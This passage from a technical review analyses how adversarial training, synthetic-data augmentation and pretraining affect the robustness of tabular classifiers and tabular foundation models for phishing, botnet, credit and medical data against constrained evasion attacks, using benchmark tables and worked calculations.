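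On CTU, RLN appears to gain only 3 points from adversarial training because the default search is too short to expose its weakness under standard training. With the larger search budget, RLN falls to 1.0% with standard training but stays at 96.8% with adversarial training. The gap is similar for VIME, at 1.3% and 90.7%.

Simonetto and colleagues report that TabNet's 91.8% on URL drops to 0% when the allowed change increases to ε = 5, so an attacker who can make large changes can evade even a network that flags most legitimate addresses.

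### Why TabNet and STG train badly

In most of the cases where TabNet fails, it still ranks rows well. On CTU its AUC falls from 0.996 to 0.978, although it now detects only one botnet row. The network evidently still scores botnet traffic above ordinary traffic, but nearly all its scores are now below the cut-off. Any explanation has to account for both this shift in scores and the smaller loss in ranking.

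TabNet and STG, the two networks built around feature selection, lose the most AUC under adversarial training on URL and LCLD. On LCLD, TabNet drops from 0.722 to 0.656 and STG from 0.709 to 0.679, while the other three networks lose at most 0.006. STG's penalty on open gates may explain its drop. Keeping a gate open is worthwhile only if its feature reduces the training loss by more than the penalty adds. Altered rows make features less reliable, so each feature reduces the loss by less, and more gates should close if the penalty weight λ keeps the value that suited clean rows. RLN, by contrast, can adjust its penalties during training. TabNet has to learn from rows whose feature masks change when their values are altered.

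None of the attack papers tests this idea by comparing gates or masks before and after adversarial training, and some results do not fit it. STG's AUC on WIDS hardly changes, from 0.866 to 0.865. Gates also do not prevent successful adversarial training on LCLD, where STG reaches a robust accuracy of 67.8% with added synthetic rows from the TVAE generator. Its false-positive rate is 39%, which is normal for that dataset.

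**Class imbalance.** Only 0.7% of CTU rows are botnet traffic, so a network could get a low error rate by never flagging anything. That would explain TabNet's results on CTU and LCLD, but not on WIDS, where it flags nearly every patient even though deaths are rare. TabNet's threshold also shifts badly on URL, which has equal class sizes. STG trains successfully on CTU, the most unbalanced dataset, but fails on LCLD, which is less unbalanced. These results make imbalance an unlikely main cause, although the researchers did not run a controlled test with rebalanced classes. Imbalance may still make a small shift in scores more damaging.

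**Settings chosen for clean data.** In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues tuned each network on clean rows over 100 rounds, then retrained it from scratch on adversarial rows with the same settings. The benchmark likewise tuned for AUC, which barely changes with a shift like TabNet's. Poor settings could easily have hurt TabNet and STG more than the others, but the published results include no networks retuned for adversarial training, so this explanation is also untested.

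A fourth possibility, which the papers do not raise and which is only a guess for now, involves TabNet's batch normalisation. This rescales the network's internal values with averages collected during training. If those averages come from altered rows, they will be slightly wrong for real ones, and the error could push every score in the same direction. This would leave the ranking largely intact while putting nearly all rows on one side of the cut-off. It would also fit TabNet's collapses under standard training with synthetic rows, where no attack is involved. Testing this by recomputing the averages on real rows, with the weights held fixed, would take little computation.

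Chance could also explain STG's result, since each score comes from a single training run. It is a poor explanation for TabNet's results, because 13 of its 14 versions collapsed on LCLD.

### Whether impossible rows teach useful lessons

Training a network on adversarial rows that could not exist should, in principle, also protect it from rows that could. Every valid row within ε of the original is also one of the unconstrained rows within ε, so a network that resisted all the unconstrained rows would resist all the valid ones. The protection can fail because training uses a smaller ε than the attacker does, because PGD finds only some of the harmful rows, or because a real attacker is not bound by ε at all.

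Training that ignores the constraints can also waste effort on impossible attacks. In the linear model used earlier, an attacker who can change only some features can lower a score by at most ε · ‖w_A‖₂, but unconstrained training prepares the model for a drop of ε · ‖w‖₂, where w contains the weights on all features. If the two changeable features have weights of 3 and 4, and a third feature that the lender controls has a weight of 12, then ‖w_A‖₂ is 5 and ‖w‖₂ is 13. With ε = 0.5, unconstrained training prepares the model for a drop of 6.5, although the attacker can cause a drop of at most 2.5. This training will tend to shrink the weight of 12, even though that feature is useful and the attacker cannot change it.

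The most direct evidence comes from Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, a study by some of the same researchers. They trained models on unrealistic examples and attacked them with realistic ones in three domains (text, botnet traffic and malware), and compared them with models trained on the same number of realistic examples. The realistic botnet attack was FENCE, which makes only feasible changes to network traffic features, and the realistic malware attack was AIMED, which modifies program files.

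Unrealistic examples protected the botnet detectors effectively. They gave limited protection for text and little or none for malware, and generating more of them did not close the gap. Malware is also where using them would save the most time. PGD took 0.002 seconds per malware example, while AIMED took 45.3 seconds, more than 22,000 times as long. For botnets, FENCE took only about eight times as long as PGD.

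To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction in which each attack moved an example and how far it went. They measured the second property, which they call aggressiveness, as

D(x, x̂) / D(x, x_nn)

where x̂ is the altered example and x_nn is the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. If an altered program lies at a distance of 2 from the original and the nearest correctly classified harmless program at a distance of 4, the aggressiveness is 0.5. Unrealistic training examples helped when they moved in similar directions to the realistic attack and about as far. On malware, they moved in different directions and not nearly as far.

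Simonetto and colleagues were more confident in their 2023 attack paper, calling unconstrained examples "sufficient" for adversarial training because robustness improved for RLN, TabTransformer and VIME. VIME's large gain on CTU agrees with the earlier botnet result. But they did not train a second set of networks on valid rows, so their results show that unconstrained rows help but not whether they help as much as valid rows would. They rated VIME as weak on LCLD even after adversarial training, and all three networks as only moderately robust on URL.

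The URL results also seem to fit the mismatch that Dyrmishi and colleagues describe. PGD and CAPGD both follow gradients, and PGD-trained networks resist CAPGD well, but MOEVA finds harmful rows in a different way. It is unknown whether training these networks on valid rows would protect them against MOEVA. Djilani and colleagues did use valid rows from CAPGD and CAA for their defences in 2025, but only on foundation models. Training RLN on URL once with PGD and once with CAPGD, at the same ε, would test this directly, and it should take a manageable amount of compute because CAPGD is a fast gradient attack.

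## Data augmentation and how its effect compares with that of architecture

Data augmentation adds new rows to the training data, while adversarial training alters the existing ones. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy's *TabularBench* tests six kinds of augmentation on all five architectures, with both standard and adversarial training. In its results, robust accuracy under standard training depends far more on the architecture than on the augmentation. Under adversarial training, the two matter about equally, and the best augmentation for one architecture can be a poor one for another.

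### Six ways to make extra rows

WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN are generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into rows while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those rows from real ones. The generator then adjusts so that the discriminator mistakes its rows for real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the competition between the two networks, not to evasion attacks.

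- WGAN trains on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it would take to reshape the generated distribution into the real one. Its designers did not have tables in mind, so the benchmark rescales continuous features and one-hot encodes categories first.
- TableGAN adds a classifier that learns how the label relates to the other features. This discourages rows whose label does not fit the rest, such as a "phishing" row that looks like an ordinary address.
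- CTGAN generates each row to match a chosen category in one of the discrete columns, and chooses categories by the logarithm of their frequency so that rare ones get more attention. It also describes each continuous value by the cluster it belongs to and its position in that cluster.
- TVAE is a variational autoencoder. One network compresses a row into a short random code and another rebuilds the row from it. After training, fresh random codes produce new rows.
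- GOGGLE learns a graph of which features depend on which, and generates each feature from its neighbours in the graph.
- Cutmix needs no generator. In its original form, for images, it pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion. The tabular version takes two rows of the same class and builds a new row from a random half of the features of each.

CTGAN samples categories by the logarithm of their counts, which can make rare categories much more common in training than they are in the data. The botnet training set has about 1,060 botnet rows and 142,000 others. If the label is one of the columns CTGAN samples this way, it would pick botnet traffic about 37% of the time in training instead of 0.7%.

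### How the extra rows enter training

For each dataset, Simonetto and colleagues built a synthetic pool 100 times the size of the original, which means 1,143,000 rows for the phishing data. During training, they paired every batch of real rows with an equally large batch drawn at random from the pool without replacement. The real rows repeat on every pass, but the pool can supply new synthetic rows for more than 100 passes. The final test uses only real rows.

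During adversarial training, the attack alters half of the real rows and half of the synthetic ones, and the network learns from both the altered rows and the remaining unaltered ones.

Besides changing the source of the rows, this set-up doubles the number processed at each step and always includes some unaltered ones. It is unclear from the paper whether adversarial training without augmentation also keeps half of each batch unaltered. If it does not, part of the apparent benefit of synthetic data could come from including unaltered rows.

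### Whether the extra rows obey the constraints

Cutmix can easily create impossible rows. A loan of $10,000 at 10% over 36 months costs about $323 a month, and one of $30,000 at 20% over 60 months costs about $795. A mixture could contain the first loan's amount, rate and term with the second loan's monthly payment. If a rule involves k columns of a wide table, the chance that they all come from the same parent row is about

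2 · (1/2)ᵏ

which is one half for two columns, one quarter for three and one eighth for the four in the loan example. A mixed row can still satisfy an inequality by luck, but it will rarely satisfy an equation. Limits on a single column survive mixing, because every value comes from a real row.

Generated rows can also break constraints. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, tested the same five generators on six datasets, including URL, WIDS and LCLD. On one dataset, every row from WGAN broke at least one constraint. On another, more than 95% of the rows from each generator were invalid.

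Their remedy is a constraint layer that corrects a row before the generator outputs it. The layer goes through the features in a fixed order. For each feature i, it works out the lowest value lbᵢ and the highest value ubᵢ that the constraints allow, given the features already settled, and then sets

new value = min(max(xᵢ, lbᵢ), ubᵢ)

If a generator produces a 45-character address with a 60-character hostname, the layer cuts the hostname to 45 if it settles the address length first, or lengthens the address to 60 if it settles the hostname length first. Stoian and colleagues choose the order that least changes the features the generator already models well. They prove that the output always satisfies the constraints and report improvements of up to 6.5% in how well the generated rows match real data and how useful they are for training.

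The layer handles only linear inequalities, but half of the 14 relationships in the URL data have the form "if a > 0 then b > 0", and most of those in LCLD are non-linear. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extends the method to rules that combine linear inequalities with "or". This covers these URL rules, because "if a > 0 then b > 0" means the same as "a ≤ 0 or b > 0". According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), developers can add the original layer to any deep generative model.

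Newer generators of synthetic tabular data still produce rows that violate constraints. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, tested CTGAN, TVAE, a statistical model called a Gaussian copula, and a diffusion model called TabDDPM. On a URL dataset, 77.8% of the generated rows violated at least one linear inequality. TabDDPM produced the fewest rows that violated rules about categories (3.1%, against 19.0% for CTGAN and TVAE), but its rows were furthest from the region that the inequalities allow. Repairing the rows afterwards removed every measurable violation. The repaired rows were better training data on four of seven datasets and slightly worse on the other three.

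All of these gains concern clean data. TabularBench's public collection includes synthetic tables made with and without constraint satisfaction, but the published scores do not compare networks trained on the two kinds, so they do not show whether valid synthetic rows protect a network better than invalid ones.

### What the benchmark reports

Simonetto and colleagues name CTGAN as the best augmentation for clean performance on every dataset, as measured by recall. Under standard training, however, CTGAN lowers AUC compared with no augmentation for all five architectures on both LCLD and URL. For STG on LCLD, it raises recall from 66.4% to 83.3% but lowers AUC from 0.709 to 0.705. For most networks on URL, CTGAN does not give the highest recall either. TabTransformer reaches 95.2% with TVAE and 94.2% with CTGAN.

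For robustness, they report that no augmentation is best everywhere, but that Cutmix is often the best, in 7 of 20 pairings of architecture and dataset. The results in their appendix contradict the claim about Cutmix. Under adversarial training, it is not the best augmentation in any of the 20 pairings. It cuts STG's robust accuracy on URL from 90.0% to 42.7%, and TabTransformer's from 56.7% to 40.3%. On LCLD, URL and WIDS, excluding TabNet, Cutmix lowers robust accuracy in 8 of 12 pairings.

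A labelling error could explain the discrepancy. The chart behind the count has no legend entry for CTGAN, which is the best augmentation in exactly seven of the 20 pairings after models with an MCC below 0.05 are removed. The paper doesn't include enough information to confirm this, but a developer who chose Cutmix because of the headline finding would probably get one of the worst options.

The appendix also weakens the finding that adversarial training alone beats every augmented version in 4 of 20 pairings. Three of the four are TabNet on URL, LCLD and WIDS, where adversarial training had already made the model collapse or shifted its threshold. The fourth is STG on URL, where the threshold also shifted.

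Simonetto and colleagues add that standard training with synthetic data can outperform adversarial training without it, and they cite GOGGLE and CTGAN on URL as examples. This holds when the models compared have different architectures: STG with standard training and GOGGLE rows reaches 74.5%, more than adversarially trained RLN, TabTransformer or VIME. When both models have the same architecture, it holds on URL only for TabNet with CTGAN or WGAN rows, and those two versions flag 60% and 77% of legitimate addresses, respectively.

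On URL, the best combinations of adversarial training and augmentation remain more robust than adversarial training alone for VIME, RLN and TabTransformer, even when the attack runs for more gradient steps or more generations of search. Augmentation also helps TabNet against large changes. At a budget of ε = 5, the best augmented version keeps more than 40%, while the unaugmented one drops to zero.

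The augmentations rank very differently under an attack that does not enforce the constraints. The table shows this for RLN on URL with standard training. Both columns count only valid rows as successes, but the first attack does nothing to keep rows valid.

| Synthetic data | Robust accuracy, constraints ignored (%) | Robust accuracy, CAA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| WGAN | 91.1 | 21.4 |
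| TableGAN | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| CTGAN | 85.5 | 21.9 |
| TVAE | 91.2 | 8.1 |
| GOGGLE | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Cutmix | 92.6 | 8.6 |

Under the weaker attack, RLN looks very vulnerable when trained on GOGGLE or TableGAN data and safe otherwise, but CAA easily fools every version. Training on GOGGLE or TableGAN rows seems to leave RLN with weaknesses that an attack can exploit without violating any constraints, though the paper does not investigate why.

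### Comparing architecture, augmentation and training scheme

The appendix lists a robust accuracy for every combination, so simple averages can show how much each choice matters. The comparison below excludes TabNet because so many of its versions collapse, which leaves four architectures and seven kinds of data, including "none".

These are the scores under CAA on LCLD, in per cent.

| Training | Network | None | WGAN | TableGAN | CTGAN | TVAE | GOGGLE | Cutmix | Mean |
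|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | STG | 53.6 | 37.7 | 44.2 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 43.3 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| Standard | TabTransformer | 7.9 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Standard | RLN | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Standard | VIME | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Standard | Mean | 16.0 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 7.9 | 13.3 |
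| Adversarial | STG | 12.1 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 36.2 | 55.0 |
| Adversarial | TabTransformer | 70.3 | 62.8 | 56.4 | 78.5 | 66.5 | 60.5 | 71.0 | 66.6 |
| Adversarial | RLN | 63.0 | 40.2 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 64.3 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Adversarial | VIME | 10.4 | 53.0 | 53.7 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 52.3 |
| Adversarial | Mean | 39.0 | 53.9 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 66.2 | 53.5 | 51.8 | 55.9 |

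Each mean is an unweighted average. Under adversarial training, the mean is (81.2 + 78.5 + 54.3 + 76.8) / 4 = 72.7 for CTGAN, the best augmentation, and (12.1 + 70.3 + 63.0 + 10.4) / 4 = 39.0 for no augmentation, the worst. This gap is about 34 points, compared with 17 points between the best and worst architectures. Under standard training, the gap is larger for architecture, at 44 points, than for augmentation, at 10. Switching from standard to adversarial training raises the overall mean by about 43 points, from 13.3 to 55.9.

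The same table for URL looks different.

| Training | Network | None | WGAN | TableGAN | CTGAN | TVAE | GOGGLE | Cutmix | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | STG | 58.0 | 65.5 | 46.9 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 74.5 | 39.7 | 60.4 |
| Standard | TabTransformer | 8.9 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 11.4 |
| Standard | RLN | 10.8 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 21.9 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Standard | VIME | 49.5 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 54.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
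| Standard | Mean | 31.8 | 39.7 | 24.0 | 42.8 | 34.5 | 32.0 | 24.2 | 32.7 |
| Adversarial | STG | 90.0 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 85.6 | 42.7 | 77.1 |
| Adversarial | TabTransformer | 56.7 | 56.9 | 40.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 40.3 | 53.7 |
| Adversarial | RLN | 56.2 | 54.7 | 55.5 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 66.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Adversarial | VIME | 69.8 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 73.7 | 68.6 | 67.4 |
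| Adversarial | Mean | 68.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 69.9 | 53.1 | 64.4 |

With adversarial training on URL, the best augmentation, GOGGLE, is on average less than 2 points better than no augmentation. Most of the 17-point span between augmentations comes from the harm Cutmix does. Without Cutmix, the span would be about 9 points.

Spans depend only on the extremes, and seven augmentations are more likely to include an extreme than four architectures are. A fairer measure is how much of the total variation each factor accounts for. The total variation, calculated separately for each dataset and kind of training, is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the overall mean. Part of it comes from differences between the architecture means and part from differences between the augmentation means. The rest comes from particular combinations that do better or worse than those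 means would predict. On LCLD with adversarial training, and with scores written as fractions, the total is 0.81, of which architecture accounts for 0.12, augmentation for 0.28 and combinations for 0.42.

| Dataset | Training | Span, architectures (points) | Span, augmentations (points) | Variation from architecture (%) | From augmentation (%) | From combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
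| LCLD | Standard | 44 | 10 | 91 | 2 | 7 |
| LCLD | Adversarial | 17 | 34 | 14 | 35 | 51 |
| URL | Standard | 49 | 19 | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| URL | Adversarial | 23 | 17 | 49 | 19 | 31 |
| WIDS | Standard | 16 | 9 | 59 | 17 | 24 |
| WIDS | Adversarial | 14 | 17 | 45 | 37 | 18 |

(The WIDS figures leave out CTGAN, because VIME and adversarially trained RLN collapse with it. CTU is missing because CTGAN and TVAE ruin most of its detectors.)

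Under standard training, architecture matters more than augmentation on all three datasets. No augmentation raises RLN above 0.5% on LCLD or TabTransformer above 26% on URL, so synthetic data alone does little for a weak network. Adversarial training raises the mean by 43 points on LCLD and 32 on URL, more than any augmentation adds on average. On WIDS it adds only 8 points, from 51.3 to 58.9, and architecture matters more there.

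The large share for combinations on LCLD suggests that the best augmentation depends on the architecture. GOGGLE rows raise VIME's robust accuracy from 10.4% to 53.2% but lower RLN's from 63.0% to 32.0%. Some of the share must also be due to chance, since each score comes from one trained network.

Most of the augmentation effect on LCLD comes from the low scores that STG and VIME get from adversarial training alone, which all six augmentations improve. RLN and TabTransformer already did well, and only one of the six helps RLN and only two help TabTransformer. If the case without augmentation is excluded, the spans on LCLD are about 21 points for augmentation and 18 for architecture.

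Leaving out TabNet also hides some cases where synthetic rows seem to help it. With standard training on the botnet data, its robustness rises from 0.0% to 95.3% with TableGAN rows and 95.1% with WGAN rows, and its precision rises slightly. Those scores come from the default search, which badly overstated RLN's robustness on the same dataset, so they should be checked with a longer attack before anyone relies on them.

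### How much of the gain comes from flagging more rows

CTGAN leads on LCLD partly because it makes models flag more loans, as a lower decision threshold would. With adversarial training, it raises STG's clean recall from 15.6% to 82.0%, but it also raises the share of good loans that STG flags from 6% to 58%. For VIME, that share rises from 35% to 53%.

Tests that Simonetto and colleagues ran on synthetic credit rows while investigating collapsed models suggest why. One was a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of the labels. For a yes-or-no column, the test statistic is the difference between the two shares of "yes". It is 0.095 between WGAN and TableGAN, 0.194 between WGAN and CTGAN, and 0.289 between TableGAN and CTGAN. The first two differences add up to the third, so WGAN's share must lie between the other two, and the signs of WGAN's t-tests show that CTGAN's is the highest. CTGAN's share of bad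 loans therefore exceeds TableGAN's by 0.289, which makes it at least 28.9%, compared with 20% in the real data. A network that takes half its training rows from CTGAN will probably flag more loans.

Cutmix has the opposite effect, lowering clean recall in 11 of the 12 adversarially trained pairings. On URL, it reduces the share of legitimate addresses that STG flags from 22% to 8%, which probably accounts for much of the drop in robust accuracy from 90.0% to 42.7%. Comparing retention instead of robust accuracy removes part of this distortion. On LCLD with adversarial training, average retention across the four networks is 0.92 with both CTGAN and Cutmix, although their average robust accuracies are 21 points apart. Retention is highest with TVAE (0.97) and lowest without augmentation (0.70).

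A threshold effect does not explain all of the benefit. Adding GOGGLE rows lowers the share of good loans that VIME flags from 35% to 29%, yet raises its score under attack from 10.4% to 53.2%. On URL, RLN flags about 9% of legitimate addresses with or without GOGGLE rows, but its score under attack is 10 points higher with them.

TVAE happens to give the four networks similar thresholds on LCLD, so it allows an unusually fair comparison of their architectures. The table shows results for adversarial training with TVAE-generated rows. "Flagged" is the false-positive rate.

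| Network | LCLD flagged (%) | LCLD robust (%) | URL flagged (%) | URL robust (%) | WIDS flagged (%) | WIDS robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 40 | 66.5 | 8 | 61.2 | 21 | 66.7 |
| RLN | 38 | 64.3 | 9 | 59.8 | 25 | 71.1 |
| STG | 39 | 67.8 | 18 | 79.5 | 18 | 59.8 |
| VIME | 39 | 66.1 | 8 | 63.6 | 21 | 61.8 |

Once a network has had adversarial training and suitable extra data, its architecture may matter much less than most rankings imply. On LCLD, the four networks are then within 3.5 points of one another, whereas with standard training and no synthetic data they range from 0.0% to 53.6%. On URL, the three networks with similar thresholds are within 4 points, and STG, which flags twice as many legitimate addresses, is far ahead. On WIDS, the network that flags the most patients scores highest and the one that flags the fewest scores lowest. Repeating the comparison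 with several training runs and matched thresholds would help test whether architecture really matters less.

### Why the results differ from those for images

Simonetto and colleagues took the idea of combining synthetic data with adversarial training from image classification, where it works more consistently. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, treat it as established that images from diffusion models substantially improve adversarial training. They also train the classifier on a diffusion model's internal representations of images, which brought further gains on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

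Tables lack some of the properties that make augmentation work for images. A Cutmix patch keeps neighbouring pixels together, so the pasted part still looks like part of a real picture. The tabular version picks features at random, which separates columns that belong together. Small errors also matter more in tables, because a slightly wrong total makes a row impossible, while a slightly wrong pixel does no harm to an image.

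A shortage of data does not seem to explain the tabular gains either. Augmentation helps far more on LCLD, which has 915,000 rows for training, than on URL, which has fewer than 9,000. If synthetic rows helped mainly by adding examples, URL should benefit most. On LCLD, augmentation seems to repair networks that adversarial training had left in a bad state, perhaps by changing the mix of classes or by keeping unaltered rows in every batch.

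The generators in TabularBench are also old by current standards. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) lists unstable training and mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of row, among the weaknesses of GANs and variational autoencoders. Another survey, *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), describes diffusion models as more stable to train. These models add noise to real data in small steps and learn to reverse the process. TabDDPM applies this method to tables, adding noise to both numerical and categorical columns.

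Better generators might bring the tabular results closer to those for images, but the recent tabular studies don't test this. Zhao and colleagues measured TabDDPM's rule violations and its value for clean prediction, but didn't attack any classifier. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) steer a generator towards synthetic tables that are difficult for the foundation model TabPFN V2, then train it further on them. They report up to 6% higher normalised AUC, but "robust" in their title refers to performance across difficult datasets, and they don't measure performance under evasion attacks. Adding TabDDPM rows to TabularBench as a seventh augmentation, with and without constraint repair, would directly test whether better generators help.

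## Pretraining, from self-supervised encoders to tabular foundation models

Pretraining is an early stage of training in which a network learns something other than the final task. For tabular models, the term covers two very different procedures. VIME and SAINT first learn from the task's own table without the labels. TabPFNv2 and TabICL learn once from synthetic tables and then classify a user's rows without further training. There is very little evidence on how the first kind of pretraining affects robustness, and one detailed study covers the second.

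### How VIME learns without labels

Yoon, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *VIME*, make a puzzle out of unlabelled rows. They shuffle each column separately, so that every feature takes its value from some other row, and then let a random mask decide which of the shuffled values replace the real ones:

x̃ = m ⊙ x̄ + (1 − m) ⊙ x

Here x is the original row, x̄ is the shuffled one, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Each entry of the mask m is 1 with probability p_m. In the paper's example, the row (1, 7, 4, 3, 5, 1) becomes (1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 1), and the mask is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0).

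An encoder turns the corrupted row into a list of numbers. From that list, one network guesses the mask (m̂) and another guesses the original values (x̂). Training minimises

cross-entropy(m, m̂) + α · squared error(x, x̂)

where α is 2 in the original work, according to *TIP* (2024), a later paper that uses VIME as a baseline. To do well, the encoder has to learn how columns go together. If a hostname is longer than its whole address, for instance, one of the two numbers probably came from another row.

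The next stage uses the labels to train a predictor that classifies rows from the encoder's output. Its loss has an ordinary term for labelled rows, plus a consistency term, with weight β, that penalises the predictor for giving different outputs to several corrupted copies of the same row. This is loosely related to adversarial training, which also encourages stable outputs under changes to the input, but VIME makes its changes at random, while adversarial training uses changes chosen by an attack.

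Yoon and colleagues measured what each stage adds to clean accuracy on a dataset of adult incomes, with labels for only 10% of the training rows. A network with neither stage reached 85.2%. Pretraining alone raised that to 86.0%, the consistency term alone to 87.7%, and both together to 88.0%, so most of the benefit came from the consistency term.

### SAINT's contrastive objective

Somepalli, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *SAINT*, train a network to recognise a row after mixing it with others. They replace some of its features with those of another row, as in Cutmix but without looking at the labels. They then convert the result into embeddings and blend these with the embeddings of a second mixed row. The network produces a summary zᵢ for the original row i and zᵢ′ for the blended version, and pretraining minimises

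−Σᵢ log [ exp(zᵢ·zᵢ′/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ′/τ) ] + λ · (error in rebuilding the original rows)

The logarithm, which is the contrastive part, is small when a row's summary is closer to its own blended version than to those of the other rows in the batch. In a batch of two, if the scaled similarity zᵢ·zᵢ′/τ is 2 for the row's own version and 0 for the other one, the row contributes −log(7.39/8.39), or about 0.13. If the two similarities were equal, it would contribute 0.69. τ controls how sharply the loss separates near summaries from far ones, and λ sets the weight of the rebuilding task. After pretraining, the developers fine-tune the whole network on labelled rows.

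Other methods use variations of the same techniques. *SCARF* (2021) contrasts each row with a copy that has new values for a random subset of features. *SubTab*, by Uçar, Hajiramezanali and Edwards, splits the columns into subsets and treats each one as a separate view of the row.

### Does it help against an attack?

VIME's scores in TabularBench are the only direct evidence. With standard training, VIME ranks second, third or fourth of the five networks on each of the four informative datasets. Adversarial training helps it a lot on botnet traffic but very little on LCLD.

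These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because VIME differs from the other four networks in both its layers and its training. A proper test would attack the same network with and without pretraining, which none of the studies discussed here does. The test would be easy to run, since every part of VIME is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and the control is a plain MLP of the same size.

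The work on SCARF and SubTab does not test robustness to constrained adversarial attacks. *SCARF* reports better accuracy when some labels are wrong or missing. *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* (2026) puts simplified versions of VIME, SCARF and SubTab on one shared architecture, which is the right design, but it varies the number of labels and the amount of missing data instead of testing attacks. It finds no significant difference between any of the three and its own method, and the average scores differ by less than 0.005. The closest work to robust pretraining may be a masked-encoding method that *A Survey on Deep Tabular Learning* (2024) describes. The method uses adversarial training while reconstructing the hidden values, and the survey credits such methods with better generalisation when labels are scarce.

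There are reasons to expect little robustness from this kind of pretraining. With p_m at 0.2, VIME's corruption replaces about 13 of the 63 phishing features with values from random addresses, whereas an attack searches for a few coordinated changes that matter. An encoder that has learned the relationships between columns might detect rows that violate them, but CAA produces only rows that satisfy the known relationships. If the benchmark also keeps the pretrained encoder fixed, adversarial training can adjust only the predictor on top of it. That might explain VIME's poor result on LCLD, though its large gain on botnet traffic shows that a fixed encoder would not be an obstacle on every dataset.

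### Models that consult the training data when they predict

A tabular foundation model learns a general procedure for classifying rows, and its developers train it only once. They generate a large number of synthetic tables from random structural causal models, which are systems of equations in which some columns cause others. The model learns to predict missing labels in these tables from the labelled rows. A bank then supplies its own labelled loans as context, and the prediction for a new loan x is

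h(x | X_context, Y_context, θ)

The weights θ are the same for every user. Changing the context changes the classifier, with no training run in between.

TabPFNv2 treats every cell of the table as a separate token and alternates between attention across rows and attention across columns. TabICL first compresses each row into a single vector and then compares rows, so it needs less compute on large tables.

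Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, worked out simple rules that reproduce most of the predictions. TabPFNv2 behaves roughly like a weighted vote:

P(phishing) ≈ sum of the weights aⱼ of all context rows labelled phishing

The weights sum to 1 and come from attention in the model's ninth layer. When Biloš and colleagues made all the weights equal, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49. TabICLv2, the successor to the TabICL model tested against CAA, behaves more as if it averaged each class's representations and picked the class with the nearer average.

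If phishing rows hold 80% of the weight for some address under the voting rule, an attacker trying to evade detection has to alter the address, without changing the context, until legitimate rows hold more than half. The rule is an approximation, and Biloš and colleagues did not test it on evasion attacks.

### The foundation models under CAA

Djilani and colleagues attacked both models on URL, LCLD and WIDS with white-box access, a budget of 0.5 and five random seeds. Because the models could handle at most 10,000 context rows in these experiments, they drew ten random samples, with and without rebalancing the classes, and kept the one that gave TabPFNv2 the best Matthews correlation on validation data. The whole URL phishing training set fits within this limit. For LCLD, 10,000 rows are about 1% of the loans that the conventional networks trained on.

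The table sets the results beside STG's from the same study.

| Dataset | Model | Clean recall (%) | CAPGD (%) | CAA (%) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 | 0.15 |
| LCLD | TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 | 0.17 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 0.80 |
| URL | TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 | 0.26 |
| URL | TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 | 0.21 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 71.5 | 56.9 | 0.61 |
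| WIDS | TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 | 0.44 |
| WIDS | TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 | 0.40 |
| WIDS | STG | 77.6 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 0.82 |

STG is far ahead on all three datasets. The foundation models, TabICL and TabPFNv2, come second and third of the seven networks on LCLD, where RLN, TabNet, VIME and TabTransformer all keep less than 6%. They are in the middle on URL and trail most of the field only on WIDS, where TabNet is the only network below them. Djilani and colleagues' conclusion that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones therefore holds only for the best specialised ones.

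Different decision thresholds explain some of the gap in robust accuracy between the foundation models and STG, but probably not much of it on LCLD. The published accuracy and recall imply that both foundation models flag about 30% of good loans, while STG flags 36%. This 6-point difference is unlikely to account for the 43-point gap in robust accuracy. The threshold could matter more on WIDS, where TabPFNv2 flags about 13% of surviving patients and STG flags 22%.

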